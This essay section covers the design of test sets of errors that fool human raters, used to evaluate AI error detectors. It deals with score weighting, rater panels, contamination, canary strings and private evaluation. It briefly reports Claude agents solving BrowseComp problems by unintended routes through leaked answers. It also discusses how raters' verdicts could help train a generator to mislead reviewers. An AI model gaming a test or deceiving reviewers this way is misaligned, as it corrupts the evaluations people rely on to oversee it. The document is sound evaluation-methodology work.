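Suppose people miss 200 of the 1,000 errors in a pool. The test includes all 200, plus 100 drawn at random from the 800 that people catch. A detector finds 100 of the 200 missed errors and 90 of the 100 caught ones.

| | In the pool | In the test | Chance of inclusion | Weight | Found | Found, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors people missed | 200 | 200 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
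| Errors people caught | 800 | 100 | 1/8 | 8 | 90 | 720 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | | | 190 | 820 |

The raw score is 190 out of 300, or 63%. But each of the 100 caught errors in the test stands for eight in the pool, so it should count eight times. With these weights, the detector finds 820 of 1,000 errors, or 82%. In general, if item i had a chance πᵢ of being in the test, and xᵢ is 1 if the detector finds it and 0 if not, the weighted score is

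Σ(xᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πᵢ).

The 82% is the figure to report if the detector will check a generator's output without human help. If it will back up human reviewers, the relevant figure is its 50% score on the 200 errors they missed. The raw 63% depends on the mix of errors in this test. If the builder had drawn 200 caught errors instead of 100, the same detector would have scored about 70%. The raw score is good enough for comparing versions of one detector on a fixed test, but it doesn't estimate a success rate anywhere else.

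Weighting also reduces the influence of wrong labels to their share of the pool, although it doesn't correct them. The weighted score is less precise, however. With 100 caught errors in the test, its margin of error is about five percentage points. With only 20, each would count 40 times and the margin would be about ten points.

Weighting can't make up for items that had no chance of being selected. If the test included none of the 800 caught errors, the detector might find all of them or none, so its score on the pool could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. The same problem affects errors that the label check always rejects and generators that the builder left out.

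*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* shows why a comparison set is useful. On the hard subset chosen by AI judges' errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 70.5% of the items with omitted conditions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 59.2%. On the hard subset built without using those errors, the gap disappeared (33.3% for Haiku, 36.7% for Sonnet), though it had only 30 such items, so neither figure is precise. A random sample alone would not have been enough either, because most judges scored above 90% on most measures in the full pool.

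### Fresh raters and experts

Some items fool raters only by chance, so selecting items that fooled raters inflates the measured misjudgement rate. Builders can correct this by collecting verdicts from new raters after selection. One new verdict on each of 200 items is enough for a rough average. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) separated selection from measurement in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Their test asked whether a statement follows from a paragraph. They collected 15 verdicts on each item and dropped the 21 items that nine or fewer people had judged correctly. They then collected five new verdicts on each remaining item and measured human accuracy at 93.2%. They removed items that people got wrong, whereas a human-error filter keeps them, but reusing the first 15 verdicts would have biased their estimate too.

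A builder who can't afford a second panel can set aside one rater's verdicts before filtering and use them only for the estimate. Either way, the builder should report the new verdicts but not filter on them, because a second round of filtering concentrates wrong labels further.

Catching wrong labels, which the earlier arithmetic showed can make up almost half of a filtered set, requires better judges rather than more raters. Kumaran and colleagues screened their participants by job role but did not verify their expertise, and those participants accepted nearly every rewritten question, including those the AI check had rejected. Two experts checking 200 items make 400 judgements, far fewer than the roughly 4,000 ratings needed to find those items, but each expert judgement costs much more.

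The experts should see the filtered items mixed with randomly chosen ones, without knowing which are which. Otherwise they may start to assume that every label is suspect. The random items should include answers with a gold label of "correct" that every rater accepted. Any of these that turn out to be wrong are especially valuable, because they fooled both the raters and the source of the labels.

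Strict agreement rules remove a larger share of difficult items than of ordinary ones. When Wallace and colleagues collected training items, they kept a statement only if all three checkers agreed on its label, or four out of five did after a disagreement. This rule eliminated 30% of the statements written in the ordinary way and 37% of those written to fool a model that kept improving. Some of the extra losses were probably bad items, but others may have been good items that were hard to judge.

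### Quotas by failure type

Builders can set a quota for each failure type, so that the test includes more than a few items of the types people usually catch. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* used judges' errors to choose a hard subset, which had only 16 items with reversed logic. Haiku's accuracy on those could plausibly have been anywhere from 44% to 84%, compared with 77% to 87% on the 152 items with fabricated facts.

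Quotas can take a lot of work to fill. If a failure type makes up 2% of a generator's errors, and people miss it 20% of the time, the builder has to go through about 25,000 errors to find 100 missed examples. The builder also has to identify the type of every error, which is harder than deciding whether an answer is wrong. Equal quotas don't match the mix of error types in the pool or in the errors that people miss, so the builder should report a score for each type and weight the scores to get an overall figure.

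Builders can also control the mix by fixing the subject matter in advance. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) found that people paid to fool a model changed the kinds of questions they wrote. Among 1,130 questions that fooled the language model BERT, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 in a matching set written without a model. They suggest giving writers existing questions to edit, which would keep the topics closer to the original mix. A builder who plants errors could do the same by assigning both the answer and the type of error.

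### Filtering good items too

A two-sided filter also selects good items that people wrongly reject. The builder then has to include items that people judge correctly, or a detector could succeed by contradicting people. In the example with 1,000 answers, the pool divides into four groups:

| | Most raters accepted | Most raters rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 90 | 210 |
| Correct answers | 620 | 80 |

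Suppose the builder takes 50 items from each group. A detector that flags every convincing answer is then right on half of the 200 items, so this shortcut does no better than guessing. To estimate performance on the pool, the builder weights the wrong answers by 1.8 and 4.2 and the correct ones by 12.4 and 1.6.

This design needs few extra ratings, since blind raters have to judge correct answers anyway. But unless the builder makes the test larger, it will include only 50 of the 90 most deceptive errors. The case for the design is based only on arithmetic, because nobody seems to have compared one-sided and two-sided filters on the same pool. Suitable items should be plentiful, at least for pictures, since even the expert artists in the study by Ha and colleagues often mistook human art for AI-made art.

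### Training detectors on items that fool people

Developers may also want to train detectors on a filtered set. The best evidence on this comes from training question-answering models on questions written to fool a model rather than people. Kaushik and colleagues had 741 people write questions about short Wikipedia passages, randomly assigning them to try to fool BERT, try to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, or write without a model. Those trying to fool a model earned a bonus for each success. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

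The researchers then built three training sets of 11,300 questions on the same passages. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT. Another was a random selection from the people who were trying to fool it, whether or not they had succeeded. The third contained ordinary questions. This table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the official answer after training RoBERTa, a stronger model, on each set:

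| Test | Only questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the same writers | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| An earlier set written to fool BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |

Training on questions meant to fool a model helped on the last two tests, which were also written to fool models, but hurt on the first three. BERT did significantly better on nine of twelve outside tests when trained on ordinary questions instead, and by more than ten points on six of them.

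The comparison between the first two columns most closely resembles filtering, and the unfiltered questions did better in every row. Wrong labels may partly explain this. Kaushik and colleagues had other people check only about a fifth of the questions, and a question with a wrong official answer is particularly likely to "fool" a model. Adding the original 23,100 training questions narrowed the gap on some tests but not all.

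Wallace and colleagues suspected that one round was too few. They ran 20 rounds with three groups of writers working from the same ten paragraphs. One group wrote without a model, one tried to fool a fixed model, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. The researchers tested the results on about 1,000 statements that experts had written without a model.

Training on ordinary statements gave the best results for the first four rounds. By the end, training on statements written to fool the updated model produced 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary ones, and reached 84.4% accuracy. Statements written to fool a model that was never updated helped significantly less. Statements written to fool a model cost about twice as much as ordinary ones, but Wallace and colleagues judged the expense worthwhile because a few helped more than many ordinary ones.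 On two outside tests, however, all three kinds of training gave similar results.

The two studies are compatible. Given enough rounds, items that fool a model can improve performance on the task they come from, but neither study found a general improvement elsewhere. Researchers don't seem to have repeated either experiment with current models. The code critics that McAleese and colleagues trained benefited from inserted bugs, but that comparison didn't use a human-error filter. A sensible approach for detectors is to add filtered items to ordinary training data, keep adding new ones as generators change, and test on items from a different source.

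### How test items leak

A test no longer measures much once developers have trained a model on it, and training data often include test items by accident. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, and found exact copies of about half the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic test, and reworded versions of 78% of the problems in CodeForces, a programming test. Olmo's developers had tried to remove test items, but the usual filters detect shared runs of words, so they miss rewordings.

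The researchers also trained the model on copies of half the items in a test. On some tests, scores rose by about 20% on both that half and the unseen half, while scores on related tests generally did not rise. This is a problem for builders who publish some items as examples and keep the rest private, because a detector trained on the public items could score higher on the private ones without getting better at detecting errors in general.

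Systems that can search the web may also find answers during a test. Anthropic reviewed its results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and flagged 11 more cases in which a group of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents had solved a problem in an unintended way. When the company blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the agents got only five right.

### Do marker strings work?

A marker string, often called a canary, is a unique sequence of characters that a builder puts in every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for it and remove any document that contains it. If a model can later reproduce the string, some document with the marker stayed in the training data.

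Developers have a poor record of filtering out documents that contain these markers. According to the online post *Reasons to care about canary strings*, GPT-4, Claude Opus 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 have reproduced the marker from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, as have the more recent Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A model that can reproduce the marker hasn't necessarily trained on the test itself, since the string also appears in blog posts and discussions. But its ability to do so shows that its developers didn't remove every document containing the marker.

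Google chose to filter for the text of the test questions instead of markers. A reply to the post defends this as the stronger method because it also catches copies without a marker. The post argues for using both, since a marker can catch discussions that don't quote the questions exactly. Neither method reliably catches rewordings. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that a marker doesn't stop a developer who wants to train on the test.

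Markers can still reveal leaks. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, puts the same marker in its public files and on every private item. If a model reproduces the marker even though its developer never had the public files, the private items have probably leaked. But it is hard to prove that the developer never had them, so a separate marker for the private items would give clearer evidence.

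*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) describes a different check, which needs no marker. The tester shows a model some examples from a test before asking it about others. The examples usually make the model more confident if the test is new to it, but may make it less confident if it trained on the test. A builder could use this method to decide when to retire a set, if the developer gives access to the model's confidence.

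### Private items

Private test items work better than markers as long as they stay private. ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles, has both public and semi-private sets. According to a correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the company had trained on the public test puzzles as well as the public training ones. It replaced the public test scores it had first reported with scores on the semi-private set, which it had not trained on. Anthropic had no such replacement for AIME 2025, a public mathematics contest. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on it, and the company warned that leaked answers may have inflated the result.

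Testing someone else's model on private items has usually required either the tester to reveal the items or the developer to hand over the model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way around this. Google tested a small Gemini model inside a sealed computing environment, where the company couldn't see the questions and the testers couldn't see the model's internal numbers. The questions came from unpublished sets belonging to Singapore's AI safety institute and the industry group MLCommons, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The same arrangement could keep a filtered set private while companies test their detectors on it. However, it is only a pilot, and it doesn't help outsiders judge the quality of the questions and labels.

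### Limiting what a persuader can learn

Withholding raters' verdicts makes a set less useful for training a persuasive generator, but only if the set also contains wrong answers that people caught. If every wrong answer in the set fooled people, publishing the items reveals the verdicts. In the balanced set with 50 items from each group, half of the wrong answers fooled most raters, and a reader can't easily tell which half. The builder would have to withhold the weights as well, because a weight of 1.8 or 4.2 would show which group an item came from. Outsiders would then send their detectors' verdicts to the builder, who would calculate the scores.

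Publishing even coarse or partial verdicts is unsafe, because a weak predictor of what convinces people can be enough to select convincing items. Builders should keep any model that predicts the verdicts private for the same reason.

Builders who release the data only on request can check who wants it and why, and set terms. Isaac and colleagues say that contracts have long kept outside testers' questions confidential, but builders can't use a contract to recall a leaked copy. Putting a different marker in each recipient's copy would at least help them trace the source. These restrictions make the most sense for test sets that reveal the weaknesses of specialized reviewers.

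Replacing the test set regularly limits the damage from leaks and keeps up with changes in generators and raters. It is expensive, because each new set needs its own ratings and label checks. The builder also has to run some detectors on both the old and new sets, because otherwise a change in scores could mean only that the new set is easier or harder. Collecting one large set and releasing it in batches takes less organizing, but the later batches won't include errors from newer generators.

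### The cost to outside checking

Restricting access to a test makes its mistakes harder to find. Outsiders discovered many of the wrong answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* because they could read the questions. If a filtered set is private, its builder might mistake a high rate of wrong labels for difficulty, and nobody else could correct the error. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether the filter had favored a few failure types or a particular writing style.

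ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on a Canadian government website, advises evaluators to share enough information for others to understand and trust their results. For a filtered set, that would include the size of the source pool, the rule for keeping items, the raters' time and tools, the mix of failure types before and after filtering, and the error rate that experts found in the labels, all of which builders can share without revealing which answers fooled people.

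Summary figures still depend on the builder's honesty and competence, so an independent auditor should be able to inspect a random sample of the items, labels and verdicts. For most sets, the builder could also reasonably publish each set after replacing it, so that anyone can check past scores. But the same kinds of errors may still fool people after the test is replaced. If the raters were pharmacists or security reviewers, their old verdicts could help someone train a model to mislead others in those jobs, so those verdicts should probably go only to auditors.
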